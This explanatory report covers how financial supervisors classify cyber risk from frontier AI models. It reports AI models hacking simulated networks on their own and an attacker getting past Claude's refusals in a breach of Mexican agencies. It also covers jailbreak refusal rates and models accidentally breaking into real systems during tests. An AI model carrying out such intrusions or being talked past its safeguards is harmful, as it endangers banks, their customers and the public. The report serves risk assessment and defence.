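# Cyber risks from frontier AI models in the financial sector, and why supervisors treat them as ICT risk

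## What operational risk, ICT risk and cyber risk mean

Some of the most capable AI models can now find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. Banks, insurers and securities markets run on software, so their supervisors had to decide how to classify this danger and which rules applied. Most used their existing rules. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a review for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, found that authorities were reinforcing their existing frameworks for cyber risk and operational resilience rather than writing a separate regime for AI-driven attacks. The EU classifies the danger as information and communication technology (ICT) risk,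 while other jurisdictions usually classify it as technology risk or operational risk.

### An attack on a payment system

Suppose a bank sends its customers' payments through a server that runs a widely used commercial program. A mistake in the program causes the server to run part of a certain kind of malformed message as a command. That mistake is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use. It is a zero-day because the program's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. An intruder discovers the vulnerability and writes an exploit, a short script that uses the vulnerability by sending such a message. The intruder uses the script to get onto the server, copies an administrator's password and changes the account numbers on outgoing payments. The bank notices the next morning and shuts the payment system down for two days.

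Eventually the maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch, a software change that removes it. The bank still has to test the patch before installing it, because a bad patch can stop payments too. The maker's other customers must do the same, and the exploit keeps working on each customer's machines until that customer has installed the patch. If an honest researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does, the maker usually has 90 days to produce a patch before the flaw becomes public, according to the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). The ESRB is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

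The official definitions are somewhat wider than the example. The main EU law here is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets common technology rules for banks, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms. Under DORA, a vulnerability can lie in a process or a control as well as in code, so a rule that lets one employee release a large payment alone could count. The ESRB's definition of an exploit also includes techniques and methods, so a practised way of talking a help desk into resetting a password seems to qualify. The ESRB uses the term "weaponisation" for the further step of preparing an exploit to work systematically or at scale.

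### Operational risk

Bankers sort risks largely by where the loss comes from. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower fails to repay, and market risk is the risk that prices move the wrong way. Operational risk covers losses from running the business itself. The standard definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes global standards for banks. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from “inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems” or from external events. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank needs.

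The payment attack fits this definition in two ways, since the server was a failed system and the intruder was an external event. The Committee counts legal risk as operational risk, so a fine for the outage would also be included. The definition excludes strategic and reputational risk. If customers leave over the following year because they no longer trust the bank, the lost business falls outside the definition, even if the attack clearly caused the loss.

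### ICT risk, clause by clause

Nearly everything in the debate about AI-driven attacks depends on how Article 3, point 5 of DORA defines ICT risk.

The definition begins with "any reasonably identifiable circumstance". A circumstance is a state of affairs, so the risk exists before anything goes wrong. The bank in the example carried ICT risk for as long as the flawed program was on its payment server, whether or not an intruder ever came. "Reasonably identifiable" limits this to circumstances a competent firm could spot. Any bank can identify the general circumstance that the software it buys contains undiscovered flaws, even though none could have listed that particular zero-day in advance. On the most natural reading, the bank has to manage that general circumstance.

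The circumstance must also arise “in relation to the use of network and information systems”, which roughly means computers, the networks that join them and the data they hold. This requirement is broad, and the systems need not belong to the firm. ICT risk can reach a firm through a technology supplier or the supplier's subcontractors, and the European Union uses a separate term for this, ICT third-party risk.

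The third clause lists what the circumstance might compromise, from the security of the systems outward to the tools and processes that depend on technology, the firm's operations and the services it provides. In the example, these would be the server, the routing of payments, the bank's daily settlement work and the customers' ability to pay their rent. Because the wording is "may compromise", the circumstance only has to make compromise possible.

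The last part of the definition is the harm, “adverse effects in the digital or physical environment”. Altered account numbers are a digital effect, and a cash machine that does not dispense money is a physical one.

The sentence doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers an intruder, an engineer who installs the wrong file, and a burst pipe above the server room. It also doesn't name a technology, so it applies whether the intruder wrote the exploit by hand or had an AI model write it. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a joint statement by the EU's three sector-wide supervisory agencies, describes the EU's rules as "technology-neutral" partly for this reason, and supervisors rely on that neutrality when they argue for treating cyber risks from frontier AI as ICT risk.

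DORA defines incidents separately from risk. An ICT-related incident is an event the firm did not plan that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. Of these terms, only a cyber-attack requires an attacker. It is a malicious ICT-related incident in which someone tries to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without permission. The definition covers “any threat actor” and, again, any method.

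### How the categories nest

Cyber risk has two common meanings. The narrower one is the part of ICT risk that comes from deliberate attack. The broader one appears in the Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a glossary for financial authorities, which defines cyber risk as the combination of the probability and impact of cyber incidents, “whether resulting from malicious activity or not”. The Board heard mixed views on this when it revised the glossary, but kept the broad meaning because most financial authorities already used it. The narrow meaning is more useful for AI-driven attacks because it separates deliberate attacks from accidents, such as an engineer using the wrong file.

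EU law on bank capital treats ICT risk as a type of operational risk. The EU's amended Capital Requirements Regulation, which governs how much capital banks must hold, repeats the Basel definition of operational risk and adds “legal risk, model risk or information and communication technology (ICT) risk” as examples. The Basel Committee's global guidance, *Operational risk* (2026), also lists ICT risk among the subcategories of operational risk and refers to “ICT (including cyber)” risks.

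| Event | Operational risk | ICT risk | Cyber risk (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder exploits a flaw and reroutes payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty software update halts payments | Yes | Yes | No |
| A loan officer takes a bribe | Yes | No | No |
| A borrower cannot repay | No (credit risk) | No | No |

ICT risk and operational risk fit together slightly less neatly than the table suggests. The capital rules copy DORA's definition of ICT risk almost word for word, but they define it as the "risk of loss" related to a circumstance, while DORA defines it as the circumstance itself. Suppose the two-day outage cost the bank almost nothing, but thousands of its customers missed a rent payment. A measure based on the bank's losses would barely register the event. DORA's definition would cover it in full, because it depends only on whether services might suffer.

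The difference reflects each law's purpose. In DORA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union calls ICT security part of operational risk but criticizes earlier rules for often addressing it with a capital requirement. Capital absorbs losses but does not detect an intruder or restart a server, so DORA aims at operational resilience. The Basel Committee defines this as a bank's ability to deliver critical operations through disruption, and assumes that disruptions will occur.

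Banks' loss records also reflect this nesting. Under a delegated regulation (detailed rules that the European Commission adopts to fill in a law), the European Union requires larger banks to sort each operational loss into one of seven event types, such as external fraud or “business disruption and system failures”. Banks then attach tags to the loss, including two for ICT risk, one for losses from cyber-attacks and one for other ICT losses. “Cyber” is therefore a tag, not an event type. A bank would file stolen customer data under external fraud, and an attack that only knocked out its servers would presumably go under system failures, but both would carry the cyber tag. A loss can have several tags, so one that involves a technology supplier gets both an ICT tag and a third-party tag. These rules are recent and take effect twenty days after their publication in the EU's Official Journal,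 according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR* (2026).

Model risk is the category most likely to confuse newcomers, because the "model" is usually not an AI model. The European Union defines model risk as the risk of loss from decisions based mainly on a bank's internal models, when those models are badly designed, built, used or monitored. A typical example is a mistake in a pricing formula. If an AI system is part of the bank's pricing model and makes an error, that error could count as model risk under the European Union's rules on recording losses. An outsider using an AI model to break into the bank is not model risk, because the bank has made no decision based on that model's output.

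### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that disruption spreads until the financial system can no longer provide the services the economy needs. The categories so far describe where harm starts, and harm that starts in any of them can become systemic. Bad loans can disrupt the whole system, and so can a failed payment server if enough other firms depend on it.

DORA's recitals describe how this might happen with technology. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms whose systems depend on one another, and an incident at any one of them could spread to the rest across borders. It could also cause a liquidity run, in which depositors and lenders lose confidence and all withdraw their money at once. A run can bring down a firm even if its own computers never failed.

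The same danger can therefore be both an ICT risk and a systemic risk. The European Systemic Risk Board writes in its warning that the new AI models “increase inherent ICT risk” and also calls them a source of systemic risks. The two descriptions are compatible, but they leave open whether tools designed for ICT risk are enough to address systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act uses the term in a third way. Its category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" covers powerful models whose providers face stricter duties, and is not specific to the financial system.

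### What counts as a frontier AI model

The European Systemic Risk Board defines frontier AI models as “advanced general-purpose AI models capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations”. General-purpose means the model can do many kinds of task, so a program that only scans code for bugs would not qualify. The definition sensibly covers both attack and defence, because intruders and banks can use the same skill to find flaws.

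Crisanto and colleagues use the term differently, for the most advanced AI models currently available. Under their definition, a model stops counting once enough better ones appear. The ESRB's definition depends on what a model can do, so a model that was the best in the world in spring 2026 and has since fallen behind would still count if it could make a real difference to an attack. This is the better definition for a supervisor, since a bank's defences do not improve when a stronger model comes out. Its weakness is that the ESRB gives no threshold or test for the word “materially”.

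### The authorities

Some of these bodies can give banks orders, while others can only publish advice. The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which EU law calls significant institutions, and can make demands of them individually. National authorities supervise most other firms.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Their main job is to get national supervisors to apply the same rules in the same way. They also draft much of the technical detail. The EBA, for example, prepared the rules on sorting operational losses. DORA gave the ESAs a more direct role as Lead Overseers, who examine the critical third-party providers, the technology companies on which a large part of the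 financial sector depends.

The ESRB studies the financial system as a whole and does not supervise individual firms. It issues warnings and recommendations, including the June 2026 warning on frontier AI models.

The other two bodies are global. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not legally binding. The Basel Committee's standards also have no legal force until legislators copy them into law, as the EU did with the definition of operational risk.

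## What frontier AI models can do in a cyberattack

In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Zero Energy simulates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier test networks. It left none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices, so a model had to find a way in that nobody had planned. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model, also succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test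 in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains several ways in which a real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. That probably matters most for a large bank, whose monitoring team works around the clock and would have many hours to notice a typical run. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining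 a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, so it had fewer ways in but was easier to explore. AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests where models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, which Irregular calls "elite".

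OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the rating justified. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level and that it found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

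AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covers three new networks that have protections such as real-time antivirus software. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy. AISI's published results for that network do not cover Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few for a difference of one to be meaningful. The more important difference is that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, while anyone can download Kimi.

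### The spring 2026 tests

Financial supervisors wrote many of their warnings in the summer of 2026, when the best evidence came from older tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

AISI starts with short capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises have four levels of difficulty, and the expert level typically calls for ten or more years of experience. *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), reports success rates on expert tasks of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The gap is too small to rank the two models. Each exercise tests skills in isolation, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, so a high score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

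AISI tests whether models can link many attack steps together in simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords, until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but each is much larger. The model has to cross from an office network into the control system of a simulated power plant and disrupt the cooling.

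AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The previous generation of models, from the end of 2025, completed on average only 34% of The Last Ones, according to ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, and did so only in a newer version than the one AISI had first tested. A model can therefore become more dangerous without getting a new name, and a supervisor who tracks the threat by counting releases could miss the change.

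These ranges were much easier than Zero Energy. Crisanto and colleagues list the main limits, drawing on a paper by Folkerts and colleagues that describes the ranges. The ranges had no active defenders, no realistic detection systems and no strong penalties for actions that would normally set off an alert. Their networks held fewer machines, users and files than a real company's, and the attacks began from inside the network. In the spring, AISI therefore concluded only that the models could attack small, weakly defended networks once they had access.

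### Turning flaws into exploits

ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether a model that knows about a flaw can exploit it. Its 898 tasks are based on real, known vulnerabilities. In each task, the model receives evidence that a particular flaw exists and has to write an exploit with a concrete effect, such as running unauthorised code.

Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Mythos Preview produced about ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only a few months earlier, in February 2026. Opus 4.6 could already find zero-days in complex software, but it produced only 15 working exploits. Mythos Preview still failed to exploit roughly five in six flaws. Later models have improved on a different public benchmark, ExploitBench, and Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on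 it.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each short exercise would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold a year.

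The estimated doubling time is not precise to a tenth of a month, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' guesses for the others. Only six exercises take eight hours or more. But the trend does not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. Figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks more generally, give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

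A bigger problem is that the 4.7-month estimate predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time, so they were too easy to show the limit of its ability. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What an attack costs

AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. An attacker also pays for failed attempts. On The Last Ones, a small, undefended test network, six attempts in ten succeeded in taking control. At that rate, each success would take 1.67 attempts on average and cost about $8,300 to $16,700.

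An expert charging $200 an hour would need about 20 hours for the same network and cost $4,000, so using Mythos Preview is not obviously cheap. Based on the BIS figures, its advantage was that an attacker could run many copies at once and would not need to find a skilled accomplice.

A cheaper model can lower the cost of a successful attack even if it fails more often. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 costs $1,000 to $2,000 an attempt, about a fifth of the price of Mythos Preview. It succeeded half as often, but each success would still cost only about $3,300 to $6,700. The cheapest models, such as DeepSeek's, cost $50 to $100 an attempt, but the low price is of little use to an attacker if the attempt stalls. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

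In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The BIS estimate for a run with the similar Claude Opus 4.8 is far higher, at $1,000 to $2,000. AISI's costs are probably lower because a model working through a long attack rereads the same text at every step, and AI companies charge much less for repeated text. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as Opus, as the BIS estimate assumes, it would cost about $425 per attempt and $700 per success based on AISI's figures.

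By the end of 2026 success had become cheaper still, and on harder networks.

| Model | Test network | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | $8,300–16,700 (BIS prices) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | $3,300–6,700 (BIS prices) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |
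| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges with antivirus | 3 of 10 on one range | $42 |

The table exaggerates the fall in cost, because the first two rows use the BIS's prices and the others use AISI's. The figure for Kimi comes from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If it leaves out failed runs, and those cost as much as successful ones, then with three successes in ten runs the real cost per success would be $140. None of these figures includes the attacker's other expenses, such as the cost of choosing a victim and getting into its network.

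Even with those caveats, computing costs no longer keep many attackers out. The ESRB concludes that financial firms face many more potential attackers, because people who could not previously mount an advanced operation can now do so on a fairly low budget. Defenders can use the same cheap tools, but Aldasoro and colleagues point out that defending costs more, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

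### Staged release

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use the strongest models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it set up Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including the New York Stock Exchange and the payment network Swift.

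Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with legitimate defensive work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and offered selected defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber. The main difference was that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer requests. According to Crisanto and colleagues, OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than the public version.

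Anthropic moved closer to this approach in June, when it released the same underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. A US export order interrupted foreign users' access to both for almost three weeks.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
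|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing members |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with cyber safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing members |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trusted partners at first |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | The public, with a more permissive version for vetted users |
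| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights) | Anyone, with no control after download |

The protection staged release offers depends on the safeguards on the public versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports tests in which users try to trick the model into helping with a forbidden attack. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk.

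The head start has also been uneven. Early access went mainly to US institutions, and by July 2026 the controlled programmes had not reached every EU member state, according to the ESRB. A bank outside the programmes had to wait for its suppliers to find and fix flaws.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Staged release works only for models that stay on their developer's computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. The company then can't monitor users, ban them or take the model back. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

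In July 2026 AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well on the short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but on the cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the cyber range result less weight because it has few ranges. It also warned that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

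Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released the comparable Claude Mythos 5, and AISI concluded in December that the lag had broadly held. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Kimi nevertheless matched Mythos 5 and did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. Either the cut had little effect, or Kimi would have been even better at hacking without it.

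If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of models, and a developer could decide not to publish its weights. A bank planning its defences would still be unwise to assume that only vetted users will have such a model by the end of 2027.

### What attackers have done so far

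The largest set of misuse data comes from Anthropic, which studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic sorted 13,873 actions by these users into the 14 stages of a standard catalogue of attack methods and found AI in use at every stage. The most common use was tampering with security controls to avoid detection, followed by preparing for an attack, such as by setting up fake websites to steal passwords. Actions later in an attack were rarer, but attackers increasingly used AI after getting into a system.

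Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The company takes this as a sign that AI is making capable attacks easier. That is plausible, but the data cover only users Anthropic caught. If Anthropic became better at spotting serious attackers during the year, the share would have risen anyway.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used ordinary commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data. The security company Gambit Security investigated the attack, and Crisanto and colleagues summarise its findings. The attacker relied on Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool with subscriptions from about $20 a month, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude Code carried out an estimated 75% of the remote hacking activity. The models helped the attacker process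 information from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team of analysts.

A human directed the attack throughout, however, and got into several of the agencies by hand. Claude sometimes refused requests or asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker found ways around this. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary ones the agencies could have fixed by installing patches, changing passwords and dividing up their networks. The stolen data related to as many as 195 million people, more than the population of Mexico, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

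Attacks of this sort became more common in the autumn of 2026. At the beginning of November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements are compatible because the attackers mostly targeted old weaknesses, and the NCSC did not see them exploit any new ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's account of how the attacks work. Attackers combine software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models that they buy from illegal resellers. The resulting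 system searches exhaustively, learns from its failures and costs little to run.

### Finding a flaw is only one step of an attack

Some sceptics doubted in the spring that Mythos Preview had changed much, and Crisanto and colleagues set out their case. An attacker who can find and exploit a flaw must also choose a worthwhile target, get and keep access, and avoid detection. Most breaches start with weak login security or a known flaw that the victim has not patched, so a model that discovers new flaws would mainly speed up existing methods. Some critics also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to draw attention to its products.

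The accusation of hype now looks weak, because AISI does not sell AI models and it found large improvements in models from two competing companies. The argument about the other steps is also somewhat weaker. On Zero Energy, the Astra models had to plan an attack, link its steps and recover from failures, and they did so in every completed run.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems outside the test by accident. One of these incidents was an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The sceptics were right that breaches usually happen this way, but a model that can search thousands of systems for an exposed password is dangerous to a bank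 even if it never discovers a zero-day.

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that AI-driven attacks may be easy to detect. The NCSC describes those it has seen as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection. AISI's tests can't settle the matter because nobody was defending the networks, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for this reason. Smaller exercises provide some evidence. Irregular's set of 22 short challenges covers three skills, including evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the challenges at least once, although solving a short challenge once is much easier than staying hidden from a security team for 15 hours.

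An attacker on a bank's network also has to turn that access into money or disruption. AISI based its Zero Energy test on a research company, The Last Ones on a general corporate network and Cooling Tower on a power plant. None of the three tests measures whether a model could change the account numbers on a day's payments without the bank's checks catching it.

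## Why faster attacks strain the way financial firms fix software

A bank's first defence against an intruder is to fix flaws in its software before anyone exploits them. No bank installs every patch on the day it comes out, and for a long time none had to, because attackers could need weeks to understand a newly published flaw and write an exploit for it. Frontier AI models speed up the attacker's work much more than the bank's, so a patching routine that used to be safe can now leave a system exposed.

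### From discovery to installation

The process starts when someone discovers a flaw. This used to take a skilled specialist a long time, and the shortage of such specialists protected everyone who used the software. AI models remove much of that protection. Crisanto and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

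An honest person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which usually has 90 days to fix it before the details are published. This period is set by convention rather than law, and it protects customers only if nobody hostile finds the same flaw in the meantime. That was a reasonable assumption when two people were unlikely to find the same obscure flaw within three months, but it is probably less safe when many people are running similar models on the same popular programs.

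Next, the maker publishes the patch, and the flaw becomes public. In the past, according to the ESRB, the disclosure often included only a theoretical attack or a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flaw is real. An attacker still had to build a working exploit and adapt it to a particular company. The bank used that time for the last two steps, testing the patch on a copy of its systems and installing it on the real ones.

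The ESRB reports that current models can shorten the attacker's part of this timeline to much less than a day. It also expects the gap between the first use of an exploit and its widespread automated use to shrink from weeks to hours. The bank's testing and installation have not sped up to a similar degree.

### Working back from a patch

An attacker can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose the patch for the payment server in the earlier example adds one check that rejects any message with an account field longer than 34 characters. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch and see that only this check is new, so the old version must mishandle longer fields. An attacker can then install the old version on a private machine and send it long fields until one makes it run a command.

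Skilled people have used this technique, a form of reverse engineering, for years, but models can now do it reliably and quickly. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can work out the flaw and exploit it before a firm finishes testing and installing the patch.

Attackers seem to be concentrating on flaws that already have patches. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month. By subtraction, exploited flaws that were not zero-days nearly tripled, from about 2.5 to 7 a month.

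A possible reason, according to the Google researchers, is that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools compare software versions and read patches than to discover new zero-days (Greig, *Google*, 2026). In November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described an attack system that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026).

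### Two invented banks

After a software maker publishes a patch, a bank is exposed from the day attackers produce an exploit until the day it installs the patch. If the bank installs the patch first, the exposure is zero. An exploit produced a day sooner therefore adds a day of exposure, unless the bank still patches first.

If a bank takes 14 days to install critical patches and attackers need 21 days to write an exploit, the bank is not exposed. If attackers need only one day, the same bank is exposed for 13 days. Faster attacks also make faster patching more useful. Cutting the bank's patching time to seven days would make no difference if exploits took 21 days to write, but would reduce its exposure from 13 days to six if they took one. Exposure does not always lead to a break-in, because an attacker still has to choose this bank and find a way to reach the server.

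The second invented bank's team can test and install 40 critical patches a week, but 60 arrive. Each week 20 are left over, so after ten weeks 200 are waiting. If the team works in order of arrival, a new patch would then wait five weeks for its turn. After a year the wait would be 26 weeks. If the flow then dropped back to 40 a week, the queue would stop growing but wouldn't shrink.

The two problems add up. If a patch waited five weeks in a queue before the first bank's usual 14-day process, the bank would install it after 49 days and be exposed for 48 days to an exploit that appeared one day after the patch's release.

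Firms rank software flaws by severity, likelihood of exploitation and potential damage, and fix the most urgent first. This works well as long as only a few flaws are urgent. The ESRB worries that ranking will itself become a bottleneck when there are many flaws, because each needs its own assessment. It also worries that models can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, each of which a team would reasonably have given low priority.

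### Why banks cannot simply hurry

To some extent, banks will have to respond by installing patches faster. But customers expect to pay by card at any hour, so a bank has few opportunities to take a payment server offline. It usually patches these servers during a maintenance window, a scheduled period when a short interruption does the least harm.

Banks also follow change controls, which are rules about who must test and approve a change before it reaches a live system. The ESRB points out that financial regulation requires structured processes of this kind, and that they can slow urgent defensive work. Regulators had good reason to require them, because a payment server exchanges data with many other programs, and a patch that works in the maker's laboratory can still break one of them.

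Old systems are even harder to fix. Their designers often gave little thought to security, and some makers no longer support their software, so there may be no patch to install. The bank depends on vendors to patch newer products, and for open-source components it may depend on a few volunteers who can't write fixes as quickly as models find flaws.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the standard example of the damage a faulty update can do. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. It sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. No attacker was involved. The ESRB notes that people regard it as the largest operational incident in history, and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

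A bank that installs a patch without testing it is in roughly the same position as CrowdStrike's customers, although they had no chance to test the update because CrowdStrike delivered it automatically. A bank that has to patch more often will take that risk more often.

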